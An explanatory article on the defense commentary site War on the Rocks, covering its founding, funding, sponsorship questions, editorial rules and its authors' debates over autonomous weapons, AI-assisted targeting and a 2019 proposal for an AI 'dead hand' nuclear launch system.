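# War on the Rocks and its commentary on military AI

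## What is War on the Rocks, and who writes, pays for and reads it?

War on the Rocks is a national security website and podcast network based in Washington. Ryan Evans, a former think-tank researcher who had worked as a civilian for the U.S. Army in Afghanistan, founded it in 2013. It publishes analysis and opinion, not news reporting. Most of its authors are scholars of war or have served in the armed forces or government. One subject they debate is how far militaries should rely on artificial intelligence. Essays express their authors' opinions, not an editorial position. The editors write on the site's *About* page that they do not impose conclusions on authors or readers, and the site has run essays on opposite sides of the same question.

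### From podcast to publication

Evans had no plans to run a media company when he joined an Army program in 2010 that attached people with social-science training to brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. He came back to work at several Washington think tanks and was unhappy with what he was reading. He told Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, in March 2017 that the foreign-policy press had turned to a general national audience, while he was learning far more over drinks with officers and officials. He thought too much commentary came from "a bunch of twentysomethings with an Internet connection and an opinion".

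He began with a podcast and in July 2013 added a website, which he thought of as a hobby. In his launch statement, *Introducing War on the Rocks*, Evans (2013) said that its contributors' experience set the site apart. Ten of the regular contributors were combat veterans, and others had commanded ships or negotiated treaties. He also said the site would have "a realist lens", meaning that it would explain international affairs by starting from states' struggles for power. The present About page drops the word "realist" but keeps fear, honor and interest as the forces that drive states. This outlook leaves authors free to disagree about any particular weapon, but it probably makes them more likely to discuss AI as a matter of competition between states than as, say, a matter of human rights.

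Late in 2013 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, got in touch to arrange his first podcast interview. According to Evans, Dempsey thought the show was the best way to reach the rank and file. This persuaded Evans that the hobby could become something bigger.

Evans still wanted a small audience. In 2016 the site published an open letter in which 122 Republican national security figures opposed Donald Trump's candidacy, and news outlets around the world picked it up. Evans called most of the resulting visitors "garbage traffic" and told Nieman Lab that he wanted "the right eyeballs". In *The Story of the War on the Rocks Membership and You*, Evans (2017) wrote that he wanted to reach people in the uniformed military, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, think tanks, the defense industry and the policy-minded parts of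 universities, as well as veterans and enthusiasts, and summed up his interest in everyone else as "Meh".

### Who pays

Metamorphic Media LLC owns and operates the site. Nieman Lab found this unusual because comparable outlets tend to be nonprofits or belong to public institutions, as the Modern War Institute belongs to West Point.

The early money came mostly from readers. A Kickstarter campaign raised $4,400. In 2015 a second crowdfunding campaign raised $60,000, and Evans found another $100,000 in seed money. In September 2016 he tested a paid membership by selling trial places on Indiegogo, another crowdfunding platform. The campaign passed its $15,000 goal within a day and reached $37,835 in two weeks. Membership opened to everyone in February 2017 at $4.99 a month or $50 a year, and included a weekly webcast with experts and a private discussion forum. By March about 900 people were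 paying. At the annual price, that would have brought in about $45,000 a year and covered little more than the one full-time employee Evans had just hired. In 2019 the MacArthur Foundation gave a further $40,000 for podcast production.

Membership has expanded and is now called War on the Rocks Platinum. As of November 2026, it included ten exclusive podcasts and four newsletters, with a third off for anyone with a military or government email address and half off for anyone with a university one. Evans tells prospective members that their fees pay the staff, and concedes that the price goes up every year.

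Companies also pay, by buying advertising, which is the biggest change since the early years. In a 2019 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*, Harshaw praised the site for carrying no advertisements, because that kept it clear of conflicts of interest in a field full of powerful contractors. By August 2026 it was selling space in its newsletters and its main podcast. Its *Advertising* page offers a "mini episode" of about two minutes, in which an edited conversation with the advertiser's founder or an executive replaces ordinary ad copy in the middle of the show.

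In June 2025, War on the Rocks launched Cogs of War, a section and podcast on defense technology and industry. Evans (2025), in *Introducing Cogs of War*, thanked the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for providing "the essential resources" but didn't give a sum.

### The Texas National Security Review

For about seven years the site also helped run an academic journal, the Texas National Security Review. *National Security, Texas-Style* (Evans, 2017) announced it in July 2017 as a joint venture with the University of Texas System. The journal would publish footnoted essays by policymakers and practitioners alongside scholarly articles under double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. It would appear quarterly in print and free online. Evans described War on the Rocks as the "action arm" in Washington of the university's national security network,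 but insisted that the site remained independently owned and that the university endorsed nothing it published.

The journal appeared that autumn. Strauss Center's *Scholars Launch New Journal, Texas National Security Review* (2017) listed former CIA director John Brennan and Senator John McCain among the contributors. The site was actively involved in the journal. A later university notice, Asia Policy Program's *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens as the Editor-in-Chief of the Texas National Security Review*, identified Evans as the journal's publisher and described the new editor as working with his team in Washington.

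That arrangement ended in February 2025, when the site handed the journal's operations to the university. Klein and Maguire (2025), who direct the two University of Texas centers that jointly administer the journal, give a consistent account in *The Changing Face of War—And of Our Work*, though they do not give the date. They report that the university system funds the journal and that the university's press has printed and distributed it since January 2025, and they mention no role for War on the Rocks. The journal still covers military AI, and the issue they introduce includes an article by Nathan G. Wood on using autonomous weapons within international law. But anything the journal has published since the handover is the university's work, not the site's.

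### How an essay gets published

Authors pitch through War on the Rocks' *Writer portal*, where they first choose between the main site, which covers strategy, military operations and foreign affairs, and Cogs of War, which covers technology, industry and finance. An essay about AI could plausibly go to either. The pitch can be up to 200 words and must give the argument and the author's qualifications for making it. The editors promise a first response within three days. They decline about 95 percent of pitches.

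According to War on the Rocks' *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, authors should have personal experience of their subject, and the most reliable signs are military service, a government career or peer-reviewed publications. Long work abroad for a charity or newspaper can also qualify them, especially in a war zone. Students and doctoral candidates no longer qualify on their studies alone. Authors must make their own pitch unless they are senior military or political leaders, and the editors accept nothing from public relations firms. They allow pen names only where publication would put someone's career or safety at serious risk; in 2019 Evans told Harshaw that the site had used them three times in its history.

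If the editors accept a pitch, they invite the writer to send a draft, which should be 800 to 2,500 words for the main site. They often send drafts to specialists for review, and may still reject a draft after working on it. They want the argument in the first or second paragraph, links for factual claims, no bulleted lists, very few acronyms, and a recommendation at the end ("Don't just describe, prescribe"). An essay about AI on the site will therefore normally end with a recommendation for some part of the government.

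The editors invite rebuttals, but a rebuttal must answer the original article and make sense to someone who hasn't read that article. They also ask authors to link to earlier articles on the site. As a result, an argument can continue for years, with new essays returning to earlier ones, and a reader can still start with any of them.

The editors say AI-written prose is their most common reason for rejecting articles, and they turn down at least two a day for it. The main site's guidelines, as they stood in August 2026, allowed AI only for proofreading and banned Grammarly's AI writing assistant by name. For the separate Cogs of War desk, War on the Rocks' *Contribute to Cogs of War*, as it stood in October, allowed no AI at all, even to correct grammar or translate an author's text into English. The editors there would rather receive good ideas in clumsy English. Both desks run submissions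 through a detector that the site built, and Cogs of War checks hard cases with Pangram, an outside detection tool. The rules may differ more because of timing than because of any difference between the desks, since the August guidelines promised a fuller policy.

In August 2025, War on the Rocks ran an interview with Booz Allen's chief executive on its main podcast and credited the accompanying image to Midjourney, an AI image generator.

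### How independent is it?

Booz Allen, which sponsors Cogs of War, has a direct interest in what people in Washington think about military AI. It advertises itself as the number-one provider of AI services to the U.S. government, citing the market research firm Deltek, which ranked contractors by their federal AI contracts in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Its customers include the Pentagon, and it earns more when Cogs of War readers buy more AI.

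Evans also has a commercial interest. He founded Bedrock Knowledge, a workplace-learning software company. Its customers range "from the Fortune 500 to the armed services", according to his biography on the site, War on the Rocks' *Ryan Evans*. Bedrock Knowledge's *Expert Data*, a company post that Evans shared on LinkedIn, describes the firm as a spin-off of War on the Rocks that already serves Air Force users. It also sets out a plan to build custom AI models from the firm's courses and from data that its users generate. The award tracker inknowvation has an undated entry for a $1.5 million small-business research award to War on the Rocks Media for "Project Lyceum", a platform of courses and wargames for Air Force personnel. Lyceum looks very much like an early version of Bedrock. The award was more than seven times the size of all the crowdfunding and seed money described above.

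Evans, however, wrote at the launch of Cogs of War that the site "retains ultimate editorial control" and that Booz Allen wanted it that way. A year later, in *Cogs of War Turns One*, the section's executive editor, Jonathan Panter (2026), acknowledged that there had been "some concern" at the start about narrow interests, without saying whose. He answered that the sponsor had insisted on editorial independence and that the section had proved "independent and heterodox". He cited Matt Vallone's warning in Cogs of War that a $1.5 trillion budget request could slow reform by giving more discretion to members of Congress with local interests. He also pointed to Austin Gray's analysis of the failure of the Navy's Constellation-class frigate and Erik Schuh's argument that weapons that look cheap can turn out expensive once the Pentagon counts everything else they need.

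These essays are hardly advertisements for the defense industry, but they concern ships, budgets and the price of weapons. None of Panter's examples deals with selling AI services to the government, the subject on which independence from Booz Allen would be hardest to keep and most important to show.

Booz Allen's money seems likelier to affect which subjects and guests appear than what any one essay argues. *Moving at the Speed of War* (Evans and Rozanski, 2025), an August 2025 interview with Booz Allen's chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, discussed the company's role in turning new technology into military capability. The site then repeated the interview on its main podcast. The following April, *Why Booz Allen is Partnering With One of the World's Most Important VC Firms* (Cronin, Pippert and Evans, 2026) discussed the company's new partnership with the venture capital firm Andreessen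 Horowitz, with a guest from each partner. The editors promise "no 'gotcha' questions" on the podcast. Evans had also said at the launch that Booz Allen's expertise would help to find topics, and that both organizations believed U.S. military technology must keep its edge over rivals. None of this is evidence that Booz Allen has altered an article.

A related weakness, separate from sponsorship, is that neither desk's published guidelines have a rule on disclosing financial interests, even though Cogs of War openly recruits company executives and investors as authors. Readers have to work out an author's stake from the two- or three-sentence biography below the essay.

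Outsiders have written little about the site's AI coverage as a whole. The main exception is the reaction to a 2019 essay that proposed an automated system for nuclear retaliation, though the essay's critics attacked the proposal more than the site.

### Reach, citation and effect on policy

It is much easier to show that the right people know War on the Rocks than that it changes what they do. The figures for its reach come from the site itself. In March 2017, almost ten years ago, Evans said that about 40 percent of readers were current or former members of the military. In August 2026 the site told advertisers that its main podcast reached "up to" 100,000 listeners per episode, which is a maximum, not an average. There is some outside evidence that the armed forces take an interest. Air Force Reserve Command's official online library has a page, *War on the Rocks*, that introduces the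 podcast.

Teachers use the articles. A blogger who teaches the subject reported assigning them to students and seeing them on the syllabi of advanced courses at the war colleges, where the services educate senior officers, in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Happy Belated Birthday to War on the Rocks!* (2023), a post for the site's tenth anniversary. The blogger also admits to a long and "wholly unreasonable" feud with Evans, which makes the praise more believable. Journalists draw on the site too, though Evans complained to Nieman Lab that the *New York Times* did so without linking to it.

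The best-documented case of an article influencing officials concerns Air Force promotions, not AI. An Air Force colonel writing as "Ned Stark" criticized how the service chose and promoted its leaders. General David Goldfein, the Air Force chief of staff, replied in writing and on the site's podcast, and offered the anonymous author a job at the Pentagon, which the author turned down. Evans told Harshaw that the exchange set off a large debate about promotions inside the service. An essay could therefore get an answer from the head of a service within days, but the debate does not show that promotion policy changed. Similarly, Michael Horowitz, who has written for the site about AI, later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, but his appointment does not show that his essays changed anything.

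For most of the site's life, AI was also a minor part of what drew readers. War on the Rocks (2023) listed its 25 most-read articles for its tenth anniversary, and none of the titles mentioned AI. Alex Vershinin's essay on Russian Army logistics came first, and an article on the Army's fitness test came fifth.

### Three kinds of military AI

The essays on AI deal with three different uses of it, and an argument about one often fails for another. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Disputes about such weapons are about how much a commander has to know in advance about what they will strike, and where. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for people to approve. The worry is whether those people can judge the software's advice or merely sign off on it. Andrew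 Hill and Dustin Blair took up military decision-making with "unexplainable AI" in an essay that War on the Rocks published in September 2025. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Automation there ranges from software that sorts warning data to a dead hand, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack has killed the national leadership or cut it off. These uses can overlap in practice, since a decision-support system works much like an autonomous weapon if officers take only a few seconds to approve each target and never reject one.

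## What have its authors argued about AI in conventional war?

Articles on the site about autonomous weapons often discuss Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive does not ban any weapon, but many people believe that it bans those that choose their own targets, and some of the site's authors have made a similar mistake.

Two people who shaped the directive have written about autonomy for the site. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 original, according to the introduction to his commentary on the revised version, *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which rewrote the directive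 in 2023. He told reporters at the time that the result was "not a major policy change", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. Scharre still thought the rewrite was useful, because the old text required officials to get certain weapons reviewed but didn't explain how.

### What the directive requires

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to steer it by hand. Testers must check that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off its attack or request instructions from its operator.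 If the weapon changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must check it again.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and from three before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. Non-lethal weapons and weapons that defend ships and bases don't need these reviews.

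In May 2025, Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials kept citing a rule that there must be a human "in the loop", but that the directive deliberately leaves the phrase out. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. When missiles arrive faster than sailors can track them, an operator switches the gun to automatic, and it engages targets by itself. Horowitz sees human judgment here because a commander has authorized the gun's use and an operator has turned it on, even though nobody approves the individual shots. He would treat a missile with AI guidance the same way, because although nobody could overrule it after launch, someone would have decided to fire it, as with the radar-guided missiles that pilots carry now.

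Much then depends on the word "appropriate", which the U.S. government calls a flexible term that sets no fixed level. Horowitz accepts that the setting matters. He finds autonomy easiest to imagine against enemy ships and aircraft, and much harder for a tank or where software would have to judge whether a person is a combatant. He has an interest in defending a policy that his office rewrote, but the Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the revision did not radically change the policy, and considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

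The directive's 2023 text may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

### The argument over a ban

A ban on autonomous weapons has to define them. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, pointed out that people use "autonomy" to mean three things: how closely a human supervises a machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. A toaster and a land mine both run unsupervised on simple switches, but their risks are very different. He called "full autonomy" a meaningless term and advised asking which tasks a person does and which a machine does.

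Matthew Hipple argued on the site that opponents of "killer robots" had already lost, because military necessity would win out and such weapons already existed. Adam Elkus, in *Secret Agent Man*, agreed that critics could not hope to ban something if the word for it also covered thermostats. But he didn't think this settled the matter, because people want to know whether a machine will do something nobody wanted and who will be responsible if it does.

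In *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, Brecher, Niemi and Hill (August 2016) argued bluntly against a ban on autonomous weapons. One was an Army colonel, one was a retired Army colonel, and one taught at the Army War College. They imagined two armies that can each keep humans in control of their armed robots or let the robots act alone. Neither army likes full autonomy, because it might lose control of its own machines. But robots that act alone decide faster and can keep fighting when the enemy disrupts their communications. An army that keeps humans in control therefore risks a decisive defeat if its enemy doesn't, so both choose autonomy.

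The three authors called this "a sort of prisoner's dilemma". They added that America's adversaries had fewer scruples and that states drop agreements when it suits them, as Germany and the United States did with the interwar limits on submarine warfare. They wanted the United States to build autonomous weapons and reject any treaty that banned them outright.

They got several details wrong. They told readers to expect battalions of autonomous Russian robots in 2018, but none appeared. They wrote that the directive restricted fully autonomous systems to non-lethal force, apparently mistaking an exemption from the extra reviews for a limit on what the Pentagon could build. They also said the United States had gone along with the Ottawa Treaty on mines and cluster munitions, but it never joined that treaty, which doesn't cover cluster munitions.

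The argument could survive those errors, but its use of the prisoner's dilemma is a larger problem. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by choosing autonomy whatever the other does, so knowing the other's plans would not change its choice. Yet Brecher and colleagues say better information leads to cooperation, and they cite Cold War nuclear treaties. If they are right, both armies would keep humans in control as long as each could be sure the other was doing the same, and a treaty with good inspections might give them that assurance. Their case against a ban then depends on whether anyone could verify one. That would be hard, since a remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets may look identical and differ only in software.

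The site does not appear to have run an essay calling for a ban. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) comes closest, and it appeared in the Texas National Security Review in spring 2023, when War on the Rocks still helped to run the journal. It argues that states resist giving up a weapon that gives them a decisive advantage, even a very harmful one, but also weigh how inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. Lamberth and Scharre thought several characteristics of AI would make it difficult to control. They still proposed steps that governments could take at once to give later agreements a better chance, because even a partly successful agreement can steady relations between rivals and spare civilians. By that standard, such limits are not necessarily worthless just because states eventually broke the ones on submarines.

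About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations go much further and have called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Days before a UN conference on the subject in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The U.S. government does not support a ban and has argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties.

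### Speed and trust

Brecher and colleagues assumed that the side that decides faster has the advantage. Scharre accepts that speed pressures everyone else to keep up, and that worries him. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, he compared the danger to "flash crashes", when trading programs drive a market down before anyone can step in. Armed machines on both sides could escalate a fight in the same way, even if their decisions were bad.

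A fast machine may also face a situation its designers did not foresee. Elkus noted that a program following a fixed script will never surprise its programmer with a choice of its own, but may do even more damage in such a situation than a program that reasons. He compared the problem to sending frightened 18-year-olds into battle with rifles, since in both cases commanders have to decide how much to trust someone or something they can't constantly supervise.

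With decision-support systems, speed is a smaller concern than misplaced trust. The host of a podcast interview with Horowitz, ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, summed up the real danger as less killer drones than generals "over-trusting their dashboards". Directive 3000.09 offers little protection against this because it doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. The CSIS paper discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require the Pentagon to change its definition of an autonomous weapon.

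### Drones in Ukraine, and what became of Replicator

The best practical argument for autonomous weapons comes from the war in Ukraine. Horowitz wrote that electronic warfare there disrupts drones that depend on a remote pilot, so AI-enabled weapons are necessary as well as useful. He expects that American forces would also lose reliable communications in a Pacific war.

Ukraine was also the site of what were probably the first killings by fully autonomous drones. In about 2024, ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), who supports new rules in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. A Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By Horowitz's reasoning, whoever chose the field and launched the drones exercised judgment. But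 the targets were people, which he considers the hardest kind of target for software, and Kokhanovskyy's description suggests the drones would be unlikely to spare a civilian or a soldier who was trying to surrender.

Such attacks still seem to be unusual. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, found that drones still need a lot of involvement from their pilots. Steckler is a former Army aviation officer who interviewed members of Ukraine's armed forces.

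In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Lauren Kahn explained its aims in her War on the Rocks essay *Scaling the Future*. The program reportedly delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline, and in late 2025 the Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

In a further reorganization in July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Its planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). However, a new command of this kind needs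 authorization from Congress.

Horowitz blamed part of the slow progress on officials who wrongly believed that the directive stood in their way. That misunderstanding looks like a small part of the problem next to the obstacles Steckler lists, which better communication about the directive would not fix. He points to an entrenched military culture, slow bureaucracy, a weakened industrial base and a dependence on Chinese components for which no alternatives yet exist at scale.

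### An AI planner at Nellis

AI has moved faster into headquarters than into weapons. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, an October essay for Cogs of War, begin with a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An AI system and human planners each drew up courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. A plan counted as viable if, roughly, it could work with the fuel and forces available. The AI took less than a minute and 97 percent of its plans were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 percent for the humans.

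Richards and Arrington acknowledge that the trial was short and that the company that supplied the winning tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets, standardized the data and translated the written material for the software. That preparation matters because the AI's one-minute time excludes it, and wartime data will be messier and sometimes deliberately false. A viable plan is one that could work, not necessarily the best plan or one that would survive the enemy's response. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

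The two authors conclude, fairly cautiously, that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while people keep most of the responsibility for coordinating that information and answering for decisions. A smaller staff can disperse more easily and emits fewer signals for an enemy to detect, but it also has fewer people to fall back on when a network fails or a section chief is lost during a crisis. They therefore recommend that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first, and the evidence from a two-week trial supports little more than that.

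The Pentagon began spreading the technology without waiting for such a pilot. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders options within seconds, though people still select the targets.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The largest wartime test of AI so far was Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran earlier in 2026. U.S. Central Command used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining sensor data and managing targets. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) cite the *Washington Post* as reporting that the system generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, according to Pentagon data. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project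 Maven for a later pace of 5,000 targets in one day.

The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, so when a system can produce 5,000 targets a day, finding targets no longer limits an air force. The harder task is checking them. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleep would have less than a minute and a half for each. Central Command presumably had many people on the job, but the figures don't show how many or how often they rejected a target. Steckler separately concluded that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran, but that this had not led to strategic success.

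Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many of the Pentagon's old rules long overdue, but they object that the Pentagon built nothing to replace them. Its AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not imposed by law. The strategy also called for adopting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, within 30 days of their release. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in staff to evaluate them. Trump's June memorandum named assurance, the work of making sure AI is reliable and controllable, as one of four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it.

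Thirty days is a problem because these models do many tasks and keep changing, so a single test before deployment isn't enough. The models also write fluently and give precise coordinates, which Kane and Chaudhry fear will encourage automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. They add that poor testing could instead lead operators to stop using the system, if they find mistakes nobody warned them about.

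Their evidence on reliability is weaker than their argument. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so the models it tested were much older than those the Pentagon was adopting by the time the essay appeared. Answering short factual questions also isn't much like targeting, where the software works from sensor data that people have fed into it. Error rates for Maven itself would be far more useful.

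The Pentagon also set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Writing in August, Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

### Lawful strikes that do harm

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that even an AI system that never misidentified a target could damage the Western alliance, because a strike can be accurate and lawful and still be a mistake. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike a target within international law, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, split a coalition, or lead local people to stop giving an army intelligence. No fixed rule settles whether to strike in such cases, and Summers thinks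 these judgments will suffer most as AI speeds up targeting.

Summers and Horowitz both discuss automated air defenses but draw different lessons from them. Horowitz uses the Phalanx to show that people can remain responsible for a weapon that fires by itself. Summers thinks such defenses are acceptable because they do a narrow job within limits that people set beforehand. A system that recommends targets across a whole war has no such narrow job, and it makes recommendations faster than anyone can question them. He seems right about the difference, since attacking a commander hiding in a crowded neighborhood raises far more political questions than shooting down a missile heading for a ship.

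It is harder to tell how much legitimacy the alliance would lose because of AI. Allies who objected to the Iran war could have objected to the decision to fight it, regardless of how the Americans chose their targets. But AI does not have to be the main cause of a rift for Summers's argument to hold. It only has to leave less time for the advice that might prevent one. His essay also appeared in Cogs of War, so that section has published at least one warning about its sponsor's line of business.

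He wants allied governments to redesign human oversight and agree which judgments must stay with people before they fully integrate AI targeting systems, but he does not propose giving the systems up. The United States had already used one in a war when he made this proposal.

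## How did the site come to debate letting AI launch nuclear weapons?

The debate began on August 16, 2019, when War on the Rocks published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. In it, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) wrote that the United States might need an AI system that could order a nuclear strike. Both taught nuclear command and control to Air Force personnel, and McGiffin had spent 17 years in the nuclear forces. Other authors on the site have been responding ever since, mostly to disagree.

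### The proposal

Lowther and McGiffin divide a nuclear response into three steps. The country detects an attack, the president decides what to do, and the military directs its forces to do it. All this must happen before the enemy's weapons destroy the leaders or their communications, and the time available has been shrinking. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Missiles cut that to about 30 minutes from Soviet territory and about 15 from a submarine. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. They also worry that stealthy cruise missiles might knock out command posts before anyone detected the attack.

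Six minutes is the worst case, because a missile flying at Mach 5, the speed they give, covers only about 350 miles in that time and would have to be launched from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly close to its target. They also acknowledge that America's adversaries were still developing such missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin considered four options. The United States could make its arsenal better able to survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, and accept that many Americans would die before it struck back. It could improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first when an attack looked imminent. It could place missiles near its adversaries so that their leaders had equally little time to react, hoping to frighten them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin believe that such pressure produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range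 missiles.

The last option was to use AI. The president would approve in advance a response to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose the matching response, and direct the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on this option. They wrote that the choice was "not our primary concern" and that AI's failures were "numerous". But they put AI in their opening paragraphs and a dead hand in their title, so it is understandable if readers took this option as the proposal. They also conceded that AI would save little time if it only assisted people. Most of the benefit would come from not waiting for human approval, which is also the most dangerous part of the idea.

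### More automated than the Soviet system

The title refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s known in the West as Dead Hand. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes how it reportedly works. Once someone activates it, sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they find any, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. Russian officials said in 2018 that they had improved the system.

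Lowther and McGiffin said their system would differ from Perimeter because it would assess the incoming attack and choose the response itself. That would make it more automated than the Soviet system, which leaves the last step to a person. Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait when a warning was ambiguous, since their deaths would not prevent retaliation. The proposed system would remove that reason because it would respond before the first warhead landed.

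The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret from the Americans. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the secrecy would defeat the system's purpose if it was meant to convince an enemy that retaliation was certain.

### O'Brien's reply

War on the Rocks published a rebuttal less than four weeks later. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argued that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance. O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, belonged to a CSIS program on nuclear issues and was a contributing editor at the site.

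Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but on a long flight it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more time. Officials might not know where the warheads would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy a port but could hardly reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. It could attack submarine bases, but some American ballistic missile submarines are always at sea. Lowther and McGiffin never discuss those submarines, a serious omission because an enemy can't count on escaping retaliation without finding them.

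O'Brien is less reassuring about cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast. He accepts that they threaten Washington but says they have done so for decades, and that the government coped during the Cold War by dispersing its leaders. This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is new, but it doesn't give the president more time.

His other main objection was that a launch system could not rely on its data. He expected an enemy to feed false information to American sensors before a war, then attack the sensors and the networks that carry their data once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go at championship level, but O'Brien pointed out that the positions of the pieces on a Go board are never in doubt. He also asked how a launch system designed to be cautious enough to disregard doubtful data would solve the problem any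 better than the people it replaced.

He had no objection to AI in intelligence work. In 1962, American intelligence had a photograph of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and another of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the evidence until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected such facts at once could have helped American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba.

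O'Brien also listed cheaper ways to keep command of the arsenal. The government could use mobile command posts and backup infrastructure, or restore mid-air refueling to the next Air Force One so the president could stay aloft longer. It could also give submarine captains a letter of last resort, sealed orders to open if the government has been destroyed. Such a letter is a decision made in advance, like Lowther and McGiffin's approved responses, but a person carries it out, and a captain hidden at sea has time to make sure the government is gone.

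### One false alarm under both systems

A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 can illustrate the difference between Perimeter and the American proposal. A warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found the number suspiciously low, and the early warning radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction.

If Perimeter had been in service and switched on that night, it would have done nothing, because no bomb had exploded. Even if its sensors had also wrongly registered an explosion, a signal from Moscow would have stopped the process. A mistaken launch would have required a sensor error, a breakdown in communications and an officer willing to fire. That combination is unlikely on a quiet night but easier to imagine during a war.

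If the Soviets had built the system Lowther and McGiffin described, the software would have received a report of five missiles, matched it to the response approved for a small attack, and sent the order. Engineers could have programmed in Petrov's doubts, for instance by requiring radar to confirm satellite reports. The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack. But Lowther and McGiffin worried about missiles that are hard to detect by radar. Requiring radar confirmation may delay the response until after a stealthy missile lands, but without that requirement the software would have launched in 1983. They don't say how they would resolve this.

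### How others received it

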